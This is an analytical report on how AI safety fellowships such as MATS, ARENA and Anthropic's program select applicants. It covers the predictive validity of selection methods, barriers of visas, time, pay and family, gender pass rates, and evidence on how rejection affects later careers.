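Research on hiring covers far more people than the AI safety data do. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) summarize their 2022 revision of Schmidt and Hunter's widely cited 1998 estimates in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. Each estimate is the average correlation between a selection method and overall job performance. The last column shows the value that the correlation should exceed in about 90% of settings.

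| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Exceeded in about 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Many estimates fell because earlier summaries had corrected too much for range restriction. In about 80% of the studies, researchers tested people who already had the job and had been hired without the test, so there was usually little restriction to correct. The earlier summaries still applied large corrections taken from studies of job applicants. Sackett and colleagues advise making no correction without a sound basis for its size. MATS could calculate that size because it has coding scores for both applicants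 and fellows, but it hasn't published the spread of scores for the two groups.

In criticizing the revision, Oh, Le and Roth argue that range restriction can be substantial even among current employees. Sackett and colleagues reply that this requires two unusual conditions: the test must correlate above 0.70 with whatever the employer originally used, and the employer must have hired no more than a tenth of applicants.

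If the revised figures are roughly right, methods that sample the job itself predict performance better than measures of general traits. A structured interview, which asks everyone the same job-related questions and scores the answers by a common standard, predicts about twice as well as an unstructured one. The mentor interviews that applicants describe, from brainstorming to open questions, mostly resemble unstructured interviews. MATS's human review scores compare well with these methods. The estimates in the table correct for unreliable performance ratings, and Sackett and colleagues generally assumed a reliability of 0.60. The same correction would raise MATS's 0.35 to about 0.45. That comparison is loose, because a mentor's rating after 12 weeks isn't an employer's rating, and nobody has published the reliability of mentor evaluations.

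A newer analysis that Sackett and colleagues cite found a correlation of only 0.23 between mental ability tests and job performance for jobs in this century. Such tests have traditionally predicted success in training better than success at work. This may be relevant to the 20-minute reasoning test that MATS now gives applicants, since a fellowship involves both training and work. Combining selection methods also helps more than perfecting one. A composite of six common methods would have an expected correlation of 0.61 with job performance.

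Graduate admissions resemble fellowship selection more than most hiring does, and they show how selection can hide a test's value. Bai and colleagues looked up the careers of 2,456 people who had applied to one economics doctoral program, including those it had rejected. Applicants who scored one standard deviation higher on an exam had about 1.8 times the odds of getting a top-ten assistant professorship. Among people who had attended similarly ranked doctoral programs, the ratio was only about 1.3, which could have been due to chance. Researchers who made only the second comparison might have concluded that the exam was useless.

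The exam worked better as a minimum cutoff than as a way to rank people. Nobody with a mathematics score below the 85th percentile got a top-ten post, but people between the 90th and 94th percentiles did better than those who scored higher. Only 52 people in the sample got a top-ten post, so the finer differences are uncertain. Exam scores were also not clearly associated with getting a job in a top-twenty department.

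Studies limited to people who got in have found less evidence that application measures predict success. *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025) examined American programs that combine a medical degree with a doctorate to train physicians for research, using national data on 4,659 alumni and fuller records on 593 graduates of two schools. Grades, test scores and other application measures didn't predict how people did in the program, how much research they did later or where they worked, even when the researchers compared the top and bottom fifths.

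Small samples can explain the result at MATS but not this one, which comes from thousands of people. Selection might explain it, since everyone in the data had already won a place. *Validity of the Medical College Admission Test for predicting MD–PhD student outcomes*, a study of one university, also found that the test predicted outcomes poorly, and acknowledges that its results don't extend to scores outside the range of admitted students. In the records from the two schools, Brass and colleagues also found that publications during the doctorate didn't help predict whether graduates later worked in research-oriented workplaces. Programs that measure success by counting papers a year after a fellowship may be using an equally poor guide to fellows' careers.

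### Experiments that would settle more

The most direct remedy is to follow rejected applicants. MATS made no offer to 2,077 of its summer 2026 applicants, and in two years it could look up their papers and jobs, as Bai and colleagues did for economists. If MATS compared them with fellows, it couldn't separate the predictive value of the application score from the effect of the program. It could avoid this by calculating the correlation between scores and later success among rejected applicants alone, since none of them took part.

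*Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports no correlation between interview scores for a student group's selective introductory fellowship in effective altruism and fellows' later involvement in the group. Commenters replied that the scores could still be useful for selection, just as professional basketball teams are right to recruit tall people even if height and pay have little relation among their players. They suggested measuring the involvement of rejected applicants too. The organizers knew of only about three who had ever become involved, all after reapplying and completing the fellowship, and thought the program itself partly caused involvement. Rejected applicants are easier to include in studies of research careers, because people have other routes into those careers.

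The Yale organizers' data were also too sparse to settle the question. In each of four rounds, the 95% interval extended to −0.37 or lower and to 0.50 or higher. For the next round, they admitted everyone they interviewed, which removed the restriction at that step. A free online course could admit all its interviewees much more easily than a program that pays for housing.

A fellowship with few places could instead admit some applicants at random. To estimate how well its scores predict later research success, it would need to draw from applicants with a wide range of scores above a minimum standard. The lottery near the cutoff described earlier would test whether the cutoff is in the right place, but it would provide little evidence about how well scores predict success across the full range, because everyone in the draw would have almost the same score.

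A study needs about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, and about 194 for a correlation of 0.20. If MATS filled 10 places by lottery in each of its three yearly cohorts, it would reach 85 people in about three years and 194 in about six and a half. Mentors would also have to accept fellows they hadn't chosen, at least for those places.

MATS has already run a small version of this experiment by accident. It sent some summer 2026 applicants to mentors even though their composite scores were below its usual cutoff. With little extra effort, it could compare the later evaluations of those who joined with the evaluations of other fellows. These applicants weren't a random sample of low scorers, so good results would show only that the composite misses some able people.

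A program could evaluate a new work test more easily by giving it to fellows in their first week, keeping the results from mentors and comparing them with performance at the end. Because the test wasn't used to choose those fellows, range restriction would usually affect the comparison less than it would for a test used in admissions. Fellows who already have a place might not try as hard as applicants would, which is a reason to keep the test short.

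Better outcome measures would improve all these designs. A program could have two researchers from outside the stream grade each fellow's final work without seeing the application or the mentor's rating. The agreement between their grades would show how reliable the grades are, and the mentor's general impression of the fellow couldn't affect them. MATS already runs a double-blind review of fellows' work when they apply for an extension, so it could compare those reviews with application scores before setting up a new grading process.

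## Who is kept from applying or taking part?

Even a study that followed every rejected applicant would miss people who never applied. It could also miss those who were offered a place but couldn't take it, like 8 of the 35 people ARENA selected for its eighth round. Programs publish little about either group, but their rules, pay and timetables give a good idea of who is likely to be in each.

### Hearing of a program in time

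Personal contacts affect who hears of a program, and some application windows are short. ARENA accepted applications for its eighth round for only 12 days, and MATS accepted them for its January 2027 intake for 19 days. Someone who doesn't follow specialist job boards or mailing lists could easily find out after the deadline.

Other people hear about a program in time to apply but assume it isn't meant for them. Anthropic tells applicants that strong candidates don't always meet every listed qualification, and urges people from underrepresented groups not to rule themselves out. No program seems to have tested whether such encouragement changes who applies.

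### Eligibility rules

The strictest eligibility rules concern the right to work. For its May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic required fellows to have full-time work authorization in the US, the UK or Canada, and to stay in that country throughout the program. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* was open only to people who could already work in the US.

| Program and round | Who can take part | Visa help | Remote or part-time | Pay |
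|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, January 2027 | Any nationality, aged 18 or over | J-1 for Berkeley; none for London | Case by case | $1,600 a week, plus housing, travel and weekday meals |
| Anthropic, May and July 2026 | People with work authorization in the US, UK or Canada | None | Remote within those countries; full-time only | $3,850, £2,310 or C$4,300 a week |
| GovAI, Washington, summer 2026 | People with the right to work in the US | None | In person | $21,000 for three months, plus travel support |

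Anthropic sponsors visas for many of its employees but not for its fellows. An established researcher abroad can therefore apply for a job there, but a researcher abroad who still needs to prove their ability can't do so through the fellowship. More than 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer, so the rule also affects whom Anthropic hires.

MATS can offer J-1 (exchange visitor) visas, probably because it runs as an educational seminar and doesn't employ its fellows. A company that uses a fellowship partly for early hiring may find it harder to offer them.

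### The hours an application takes

The applicant mentioned earlier who won a MATS place for autumn 2026 spent 35 to 40 hours applying. The tests and written answers took 24 to 29 of those hours and were all due within about a week.

A student on vacation can finish the applicant's four hours of tests and questions for nine streams in a week by working about four hours a day. A parent with a full-time job might have two free hours each weekday evening and four on each weekend day, or 18 in all. After the tests, 14 hours would remain. At the applicant's pace of about two and a half hours per stream, the parent could answer questions for five or six streams, with no evening off all week.

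This may not hurt the parent's chances much. The applicant later thought that 12 hours of writing would have been enough, which would cut the week's work to 16 hours. The applicant also had a software internship at the time, so having a job doesn't by itself make the process impossible. But the parent would have only two hours to spare, and a sick child could easily take up both. Preparing an interview presentation with a day's notice would also be hard.

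Other programs ask for far less time. Yeedrag spent 22 hours applying to MATS and 3.5 applying to ERA, which made an offer. Applicants record ERA's first interview on their own, so they can do it late at night or from a distant time zone. They see a prompt, have 30 seconds to think and then speak for up to five minutes. Nobody has published evidence on whether this short process chooses fellows as well as a long one.

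Spare time may also buy extra chances at programs like SPAR, where people who apply to more projects get in more often.

Long written answers in English usually take more time for applicants writing in a second language. Thirty seconds of preparation is also harder for them, because they have to find the words as well as the ideas. MATS's ban on writing with language models probably affects non-native speakers more, since international applicants in the public policy study described earlier used AI more than domestic ones. No AI safety program appears to have published results by applicants' first language.

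### Visas

MATS is open to applicants of every nationality, but nationals of 38 countries generally can't get a new J-1 visa from the US government. The State Department's *Suspension of Visa Issuance to Foreign Nationals* (2026) describes a ban that took effect on January 1, 2026. The ban fully suspends visas for nationals of 19 countries, including Iran, Sudan and Burma, and for people traveling on Palestinian Authority documents. For nationals of another 19 countries, including Nigeria, Senegal and Venezuela, it suspends visitor, student and exchange visas, including the J-1.

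The ban exempts dual nationals who apply with another country's passport, permanent residents of the US, and people who already held a valid visa when it began. Officials can also make case-by-case exceptions in the national interest, but applicants can hardly rely on getting one.

The travel ban was still in force on September 1, 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump’s Travel Ban and Visa Pause, by Country*. In August, a federal court struck down a separate pause on immigrant visas for 75 countries, but that ruling doesn't help someone who needs a J-1, which is a nonimmigrant visa.

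The restrictions can also affect people already in the US. NAFSA's *Proclamation December 16, 2025 Travel Ban Effective January 1, 2026* reports that the immigration service has paused final decisions on pending requests from nationals of the listed countries. If those requests include work permits, the pause could keep people out of Anthropic's program as well.

Another recent change matters less for short fellowships. J-1 visitors will be admitted for a fixed period of at most four years, according to GVSU's *New Department of Homeland Security Rule Related to Students & Exchange Visitors* (2026), a notice from an American university. A MATS fellow needs less than a year and a half, even with a 12-month extension. ICPhila's *Final Rule on F, J, and I Nonimmigrant Visas Duration of Status* gives the rule's starting date as September 15, 2026, and describes a July proposal that would require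 sponsors to end a visitor's stay for reasons such as false information in an application or a lapse in health insurance.

MATS says it can probably offer a place in its London office to someone who has trouble getting a US visa. But it gives no visa support for London, so this mainly helps people who can already stay in the UK or can arrange a visa themselves. An Iranian researcher in Tehran would have to get a British visa without MATS's help or persuade a mentor to supervise remotely. MATS makes offers about two months before the program starts, which leaves little time for either.

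### Moving, pay and family

Of the 13 programs yeedrag lists, only the ten in-person ones pay participants. The three online programs are SPAR, AI Safety Camp and MARS, which begins with two weeks in Cambridge. People who can't move therefore often have to work for free, although Anthropic and OpenAI both pay fellows who work remotely.

Even a paid place can mean a loss of income. A software engineer who earns $150,000 a year, or about $34,600 in 12 weeks, would receive $19,200 from MATS and give up about $15,400 before tax. Free housing and meals make up some of the difference, but housing in Berkeley is worth less to someone who still pays rent or a mortgage at home. Anthropic would pay $46,200 for the same 12 weeks, but its list of benefits doesn't include housing. Either stipend would be much more than most students earn.

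The engineer also takes a bigger risk than a student, who can often return to a degree after the program. An engineer who has resigned needs a new job within months. Three months of unpaid leave would remove most of this risk, but few applicants can count on getting it.

MATS makes some allowance for people with families. It considers remote participation case by case, especially when family obligations make it hard to attend in person, and the decision depends mainly on the mentor. A mentor choosing between two equally good applicants may prefer the one who can come to the office. MATS also lets "exceptionally strong candidates" with other major responsibilities work 20 hours a week for a proportional stipend. The wording suggests that someone caring for a child or parent needs to be a better researcher than someone who isn't. The benefits MATS lists include travel and housing but not childcare.

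These barriers can compound. Fellows who need a J-1 visa can't do the fellowship part-time in the US, so a parent who needs one and wants a 20-hour week has to work remotely or from the UK.

Program dates can also keep students from taking part. The January 2027 MATS program runs until April 10, through most of a typical university term, and the autumn 2026 program also fell in term time. The summer program, from June 1 to August 20, suits students much better. A four-month Anthropic fellowship that starts in July lasts into the autumn term. MATS sometimes lets fellows arrive late or leave early, but its January and autumn programs would still overlap with term.

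Accepting an offer can also mean giving up other commitments at short notice. The autumn 2026 applicant had a few days to accept, and then had to cancel their housing and drop out of a master's program they were about to start. ARENA's eighth round started about six weeks after people received their offers, which may be too soon for somebody whose job has a two-month notice period.

### Who applies, and who gets through?

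MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* has the best demographic data, with results by gender for four cohorts. The last two columns below show the share of women and men who passed the mentors' bar, which comes before an offer.

| Cohort | Applicants with a recorded gender | Women's share of them | Women who passed | Men who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025 | 517 | 24% | 11.1% | 8.2% |
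| Summer 2025 | 845 | 27% | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| Winter 2026 | 700 | 29% | 10.2% | 9.3% |
| Summer 2026 | 1,373 | 31% | 7.0% | 8.3% |

Women did better than men in the two winter cohorts and worse in the two summer ones. Across all four, 7.8% of women and 8.2% of men passed. The margin of error on that gap is about two percentage points, so there is no clear difference, though a modest one is possible. Seven of the 70 applicants recorded as non-binary passed, but the group is too small for a useful comparison.

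Most of the gender imbalance at MATS arises before anyone reads an application. In summer 2026, 30 women and 76 men passed. If women had passed at the same rate as men, about six more women would have passed. If as many women as men had applied, and women had passed at their actual rate, about 34 more would have. MATS may not be able to close the gap in applications by itself, because there may be far fewer women than men working or studying in the fields it recruits from.

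These figures leave out the 38% of MATS's summer 2026 applicants who have no recorded gender. If women skipped the gender question more often than men, their true share was higher. The figures also don't cover offers, so they can't show whether women were less likely to receive or accept one.

In summer 2026, MATS moved to central and partly blinded review. The pass rate for women went from 0.9 percentage points above men's to 1.3 points below it. A change of that size could easily be due to chance, so the comparison doesn't show whether the new process helped or hurt women.

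ARENA reports the gender of its participants but not of its applicants. Women made up 7 of the 26 people who finished its eighth round, down from 10 of 29 in the seventh. The drop could come from who applied, whom ARENA chose, who could attend, or chance.

Even less data is available on race. MATS considers its results hard to interpret because most groups are small and many winter 2026 applicants have no race on record. No other program seems to publish such data. No program seems to publish its applicants' nationalities alongside its offers either. That data would show how many people the visa rules affect. ARENA says only that its eighth cohort came from the UK, the EU, the US, Canada, India and Argentina.

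Career stage is easier to see, at least among participants. ARENA's eighth cohort included eight people from AI safety jobs or fellowships, eight doctoral students, two other full-time students, one software engineer, one cybersecurity practitioner and six others. All 26 had a degree or were studying for one. Earlier cohorts had more mid-career engineers.

At MATS, 2% of winter 2026 applicants had never been to college, 35% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 36% had a master's and 28% had a doctorate. Few people without a degree apply, even though MATS doesn't require one. There appear to be no public figures on applicants' caring duties or employment, so it is unclear how often people like the parent in the example above apply.

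### Cheaper and more flexible ways to take part

Changing the timetable would be the easiest fix. If MATS gave applicants two weeks for the second stage instead of one, the parent would have 36 free hours instead of 18. The extra week would be a small part of the two months between the deadline and the offers. Short first forms also help, as long as most of the remaining work falls on people with a good chance of getting in.

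MATS asks applicants about their availability when they apply, and some may hide a constraint for fear it will count against them. If MATS asked after mentors had ranked applicants, it would remove that fear for small matters such as arriving a week late. But mentors need to know earlier about a request to work remotely, since some may be unable to supervise that way.

Remote places save a program the cost of flights and housing, but remote fellows may lose much of the benefit of working alongside others. ARENA's participants rated working in its shared London office at 9.4 out of 10, and 21 of the 26 gave it a perfect score. Many said they learned most about the field over shared lunches and dinners. MATS also considers daily contact with other fellows a core part of its program. This contact is hard to reproduce on a video call, and it may matter most to people who arrive without connections.

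Everyone who answered ARENA's survey had been able to travel. Someone who can't leave home may be unable to take part unless a program offers remote places. MATS lets some fellows do its 6- to 12-month extension remotely if their mentor endorses it, so it already accepts remote research from people it knows. It could compare mentors' ratings of remote and in-person fellows in the main program, though the remote group may be small and unusual.

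The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) tries to let participants meet in person without having to relocate. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes its first course, which ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. Participants met in their own city every Saturday for 14 weeks and worked in pairs on ARENA's materials, with help from a remote teaching assistant. TARA chose 21 of 46 applicants from their written applications alone, and 19 finished.

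The course cost A$899 per participant, and adding one more would have cost about A$382. These figures leave out the organizers, who were volunteers or had other funding. TARA estimates that its approach is 5 to 15 times cheaper than an in-person fellowship, but the comparison favors TARA because a fellowship also provides a stipend and a research mentor. TARA replaces a skills course, and it left out reinforcement learning because covering all of ARENA's material would have taken 25 weeks.

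TARA participants estimated, on average, that they had a 42% chance of finishing the ARENA curriculum on their own. This is only a guess, but it suggests that regular meetings and a fixed schedule provide much of the benefit of an in-person course, and neither requires anyone to move to London. However, TARA's organizers said they had given participants too little support and too few connections after the program, which supports the case for bringing people to places where many researchers work.

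Later results are encouraging but uncertain. TARA says 9 of the 15 graduates it tracked from 2025 got a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year. Even if none of the four it didn't track did, that would be 9 of 19. Some would have succeeded without the course, and TARA has no comparison group. The format has at least been easy to copy. *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes* reports about 75 participants in six Asia-Pacific cities for the first round of 2026, and TARA listed 12 possible cities for the second.

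TARA's Saturday sessions ran from 9:30 to 5, and participants studied for nearly three and a half more hours during the week. This schedule works for an engineer who can't leave a job, but a parent may need childcare every Saturday. TARA took an A$150 deposit, which it returned with A$15 extra to people who finished. The deposit was meant to discourage dropping out, but it could put off people with little money or unpredictable duties at home.

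A short trip followed by remote work is a compromise that helps parents, who can arrange a week away much more easily than 12 weeks. Athena, a mentorship program for women that began in January 2024, combined a week in Oxford with two months of remote mentoring. It offered travel aid to people who couldn't otherwise come, which costs less than paying everyone's fare.

Athena's announcement also started an argument about why a separate program for women was needed. One commenter doubted the diversity studies it cited, but would have accepted the simpler argument that some women prefer such programs and that offering one helps recruitment. Another argued that the field needs everyone it can get, so it shouldn't make capable people feel unwelcome. The MATS figures fit these practical arguments better than a claim that MATS strongly favors men in selection, because the large gap is in who applies.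 A good test of a program like Athena would be whether it leads more women to apply to other fellowships.

Travel grants and flexible dates don't help applicants who can't get a visa. These applicants need a remote place or a program in a country they can enter. The Cooperative AI Foundation's fellowship in Cape Town accepted around one in 100 applicants, which suggests that demand for such programs far exceeds supply. A regional program needs local or remote mentors, and the money spent on it could pay for more places in Berkeley, but applicants who can't get a J-1 visa couldn't take those places.

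## What becomes of rejected applicants?

In summer 2026, MATS made no offer to 2,077 of its 2,203 applicants. No AI safety program appears to have published how many of its rejected applicants reapplied, did research on their own or left the field. The best evidence comes from MATS's comparison of new and returning applicants and from studies of scientists who narrowly missed a research grant.

### What a rejection means

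In *The Application is not the Applicant*, a reviewer explains that a rejection is a poor signal of someone's fit because reviewers need to be right about the people they accept but not about those they reject. The reviewer therefore writes "Your application was not…" instead of "You were not…".

Suppose 300 of MATS's 2,203 applicants would have made good fellows, and 100 of the 126 offers went to them. Then 200 of the 2,077 rejected applicants, or about 10%, would have been good, compared with 14% of the whole pool. MATS would have rejected 67% of the good applicants and 99% of the others. If an applicant had a 50% chance of being a good fellow based on everything else they knew, a rejection would lower it to about 40%.

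Five such rejections would lower the estimate to 12% if the programs' mistakes were independent. But the programs read much the same résumé and answers, so their mistakes are related and the applicant should lower the estimate by less. A rejection after interviews also means something different from one at the first screen.

SPAR tells rejected applicants that the difference between them and the people it accepted can be small, and that different mentors will choose participants in the next round. It adds that some people need more skills before they reapply. MATS encourages people to reapply and says earlier applications don't count against them.

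### Returning applicants at MATS

MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* compares people who had applied to an earlier cohort with people who hadn't. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Group, summer 2026 | Applicants | Ranked by a stream | Average composite score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tracks, returning | 567 | 15.2% (12.5–18.4%) | 1.93 |
| All tracks, first-time | 1,633 | 6.2% (5.2–7.5%) | 1.51 |
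| Empirical, reached mentors, returning | 278 | 25.9% (21.1–31.4%) | 2.51 |
| Empirical, reached mentors, first-time | 513 | 14.6% (11.8–17.9%) | 2.44 |

The table shows that, among applicants who reached the mentors, streams ranked returning applicants 1.8 times as often as newcomers, and the two intervals don't overlap. The composite score can't explain the difference, because the two groups had nearly equal averages. This contradicts MATS's statement that most of the gap arises before the mentor stage and that streams don't see the two groups "very differently".

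The earlier stages seem to have contributed slightly less. About 49% of returning applicants and 31% of newcomers reached the mentors as empirical applicants, a ratio of 1.6. This ratio is rough, since both groups include people who applied only to other tracks.

The figures don't show that reapplying improves anyone's chances. Rejected applicants choose whether to reapply, and those who came close or have since done good work are probably more likely to do so. Suppose 150 of 1,000 rejected applicants are strong, and nobody improves before the next round. If 60% of the strong applicants and 20% of the others reapply, about 35% of those reapplying will be strong, compared with 15% of the original group.

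Some returning applicants may be former fellows, since MATS asked only whether people had applied before. If the 72 returning applicants whom empirical streams ranked included the roughly 12 repeat fellows estimated earlier, and those streams ranked every former fellow who applied, they would have ranked 22.6% of the other returning applicants, still well above the rate for newcomers.

Real improvement could also explain part of the gap. MATS suggests that returning applicants may have thought more about AI safety or learned how to fill in the form. It proposes recording which cohort people applied to before and whether streams ranked them then. It could also compare the same person's grades in both rounds, which would show improvement more directly if both applications were graded by the same model with the same rubric.

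### People just above and below the line

Studies of research grants can come closer to isolating the effect of a rejection. If reviewers' scores are noisy, people just above a funding cut-off should resemble people just below it, so later differences between them are probably due to the grant. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied applicants for a Dutch grant of €250,000 for people who had recently finished a doctorate. The "Matthew effect" is the tendency of early success to bring more success. The table compares the two applicants ranked just above the cut-off in each competition with the two just below it.

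| Later outcome | Just above | Just below |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor in 2018 | 28% | 19% |

Over eight years, applicants who narrowly won raised about €180,000 more than those who narrowly missed, not counting the first grant. Most of the near misses had stayed in academia and in the country, but they applied for funding less often. Winning produced no jump in publications or citations.

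If the near misses had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate of 25% per applicant, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant. On that assumption, their lower application rate explains roughly 5 percentage points of the 16-point gap between the groups. The rest may reflect the prestige of the first grant, or the time and money it gave winners to prepare a better proposal.

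A study of American scientists seems to point the other way. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won major NIH grants with 623 who narrowly missed them, all of whom applied between 1990 and 2005. The two groups had similar records beforehand. Among those who stayed active in the NIH system, the near misses published about as many papers as the winners over the next ten years, but more of their papers were highly cited. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

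The two studies mostly measure different things. Bol and colleagues followed grants and careers, and counted people who never applied again. Wang and colleagues measured the citations of people who remained active. They too found that rejection drove people out, with a near miss raising the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system within ten years by about 12.6 percentage points.

That loss makes the citation result hard to interpret. If the weaker near misses left, the rest would look better even if rejection had not improved their work. Wang and colleagues tried to allow for this by removing narrow winners with many papers but few highly cited ones, until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near misses still did better, so the researchers concluded that the setback itself had probably improved their work.

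A larger replication casts doubt on that conclusion. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* covers 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. As in the earlier study, near misses who reapplied had published more highly cited work since their rejection. But when the researchers counted everyone near the cut-off, including people who never reapplied, near misses and narrow winners had similar citation rates.

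The researchers suggest that winners tend to reapply regardless of how well their papers are doing, while near misses reapply mainly when their papers are doing well. Removing some of the winners can't fully correct for this, because there may not be enough highly cited winners left to match the near misses. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that the setback effect seemed to come from only one of the six funders.

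The Matthew effect had stronger support, though it was small near the cut-off, where 20% of narrow winners and 18% of near misses later won a grant. That gap could be due to chance. In a statistical model of all the applications, an average applicant had an estimated 36% chance of applying again within five years if they had won and 29% if they had lost. The data include only repeat applications to the same funder, so some people who seemed to give up may have applied elsewhere.

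Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, also found that British winners of early-career grants later raised more money but had no overall advantage in publications or citations. Winning was associated with more citations among women but not among men. They adjusted for applicants' recorded characteristics and didn't use a cut-off, so unrecorded differences could have affected the results. They also left out 45 rejected applicants who won a similar award elsewhere, which probably makes rejection look more harmful than it was.

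The studies give good reason to think that rejection discourages some capable people from trying again, but little evidence that it makes them better researchers. The effects may differ for fellowships. Missing a 12-week placement is a smaller loss than missing a $1.3 million grant, but fellowship applicants often have no established career to fall back on.

MATS could similarly compare the last person each stream took with the first person it didn't. With about 46 streams, it would need several cohorts to detect a difference that wasn't large. Extra funding would allow another test. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) reports that a temporary increase in funding let the American heart institute support 165 proposals it would otherwise have rejected. A fellowship that unexpectedly gained ten places could fill them from its waiting list and compare those fellows with the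 others.

### What near misses get

The simplest thing a program can offer rejected applicants is a place on a waiting list. After people declined offers in summer 2026, MATS was 12 fellows short of its planned cohort and had 63 people on its waiting list, so filling the cohort would have taken about one in five of them. MATS hasn't published how many it admitted from the list. A vacancy can go only to an applicant whom the stream with the free place would accept, so someone near the top of one stream's list may not get in even when another stream has room.

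Most rejected applicants get a letter and nothing else. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, compares letters from more than 20 organizations. Almost all the letters invite people to reapply, and nearly half recommend BlueDot. That advice doesn't much help someone who has finished BlueDot's courses, or who applied to a technical program but would suit policy work better.

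Some organizations do more:

- ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, has seven versions of its letter. It puts near misses on a waiting list and invites overqualified applicants to teach.
- MARS sends more information and encouragement about a month after the rejection.
- The Horizon Career Accelerator invites its best rejected applicants to an all-expenses-paid workshop in Washington. It also gives them $400 of credit for having applications reviewed and adds them to lists of candidates for employers.

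Programs could also refer applicants they narrowly reject to one another. LASR Labs names several similar programs in its call for applications, but applicants still have to start again with each one. In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, a MATS fellow whom several other programs had rejected proposes that a program write a letter of recommendation for someone it turns down. The letter would describe the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, explain the rejection, and include their answers. Another program could then fast-track the application.

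Such letters take time to write, and they save work only if other programs trust them. The fellow thinks a large program such as MATS, Astra or Anthropic's would have to start the practice. Programs also compete for the same people, so one that expects to have room next round may prefer not to tell other programs about the applicants it narrowly rejected.

A shared database of rejected applicants would be riskier than recommendation letters for the best of them. In the earlier example, MATS accepted one in three good applicants. If a second program judged applicants independently and just as accurately, a good applicant would have a 56% chance of getting into at least one program. If the second program copied MATS's decisions, the chance would stay at 33%. Sharing only positive recommendations, with the applicant's consent, avoids most of this problem.

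Applicants who narrowly miss a place can benefit more from taking part in some of the program than from a letter. Some people who missed the final places in Neel Nanda's summer 2025 trial phase found other mentors, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers. That would be up to two fifths of those who missed out, if the trial was as large as the next one. Few programs can offer this, because the trial must be long enough for people to produce work worth continuing.

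### Giving up and carrying on

There seems to be no survey of how rejection affects applicants to AI safety programs. Individual accounts show that it can hurt even established people. In *Rejection thread*, someone who had worked at an effective altruism organization for about five years describes a first-round rejection without feedback as "a real confidence blow". In *I am unable to get any AI safety related fellowships*, an undergraduate rejected by every program couldn't tell whether the problem was inexperience or a poor approach to applying.

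One person who replied to the student had failed to get any AI safety fellowship for at least five years. They nevertheless advised decision-makers at large technology organizations, and politicians had cited their work in parliament twice in the previous year. They suggested that the student keep applying, but also look outside the effective altruism community and accept that they might never get a fellowship.

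Others have built on the work they did for their applications. *Honest take on AI safety programs* describes an applicant who extended a SPAR mentor's work test into a NeurIPS workshop paper, although that mentor had rejected them. Reading for a MARS application led to a second workshop paper. This is an argument for work tests on open research questions, since a rejected applicant can't do much with a finished coding test.

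Rejection by one program also doesn't reliably predict rejection by another. Astra and OpenAI's fellowship both turned down an applicant whom MATS accepted for autumn 2026.

These accounts probably make persistence look more successful than it is, because people who gave up on AI safety have little reason to write about it on the field's forums. The Dutch study is better evidence, because it counted the people who stopped applying. One reviewer of the replication suggested, based on anecdote, that some researchers may stop because they conclude from a single rejection that the whole funding agency dislikes their work, even though different reviewers will probably read their next proposal.

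About one in ten returning applicants got an offer from MATS in summer 2026, assuming that those whom streams ranked did as well as other ranked applicants. That chance is worth spending one or two hours on a first form, but it usually isn't worth putting off a job or a degree for another round. People who have published or built something since their last attempt have a better reason to reapply than people whose application would be the same.

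### Is individual feedback worth the cost?

Applicants could learn from feedback which of those groups they belong to, but feedback takes time to write. At ten minutes each, MATS would have needed about 346 hours to write to all 2,077 people it rejected in summer 2026, or 113 hours to write only to the 678 who had reached the mentors. Spending half an hour on each of the 63 people on the waiting list would have taken about 32 hours.

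Programs also have more reason to write to applicants who got far, because these applicants have spent the most time on the application and the program knows the most about them. A commenter on the comparison of letters suggested giving general advice after the first screen and individual feedback in the final round, but warned that feedback can create legal risk in some countries if it suggests unlawful discrimination.

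Language models can reduce the work of giving applicants feedback. One applicant who reached MATS's third stage got long, personal feedback on their work test, much of it written by a model. Such feedback can be useful even when a model writes it, because applicants can check it against their answers. A model's explanation of why a mentor chose someone else is less trustworthy, unless the mentor recorded a reason.

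Even a mentor's honest reason for a rejection may mislead the applicant, because another reader might have scored the application quite differently. An applicant who rewrites it to meet one reader's objection may fix something that wasn't a problem. Feedback is most useful when it concerns facts, such as a failed coding test, a missing skill or the wrong track. Very detailed feedback also teaches people how to look suitable, which makes the next round of applications harder to judge.

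General advice takes much less work to give. *Lateral workshop applications* describes common weaknesses in one program's applications and reports that the organizers interviewed nearly everyone who clearly explained the field's priorities. Future applicants can act on that, but anyone can do so by asking a language model to explain those priorities.

*AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons* recommends at least two letters, one for near misses and one for people who need much more preparation. But the sample letter for the second group also blames a shortage of places and says the program turned away people it would gladly have worked with, so a recipient could easily think they had come close. The MATS fellow who proposed recommendation letters found similar praise in their own rejections "a bit hollow". If programs want applicants to believe their encouragement, they have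 to reserve it for people who came close.

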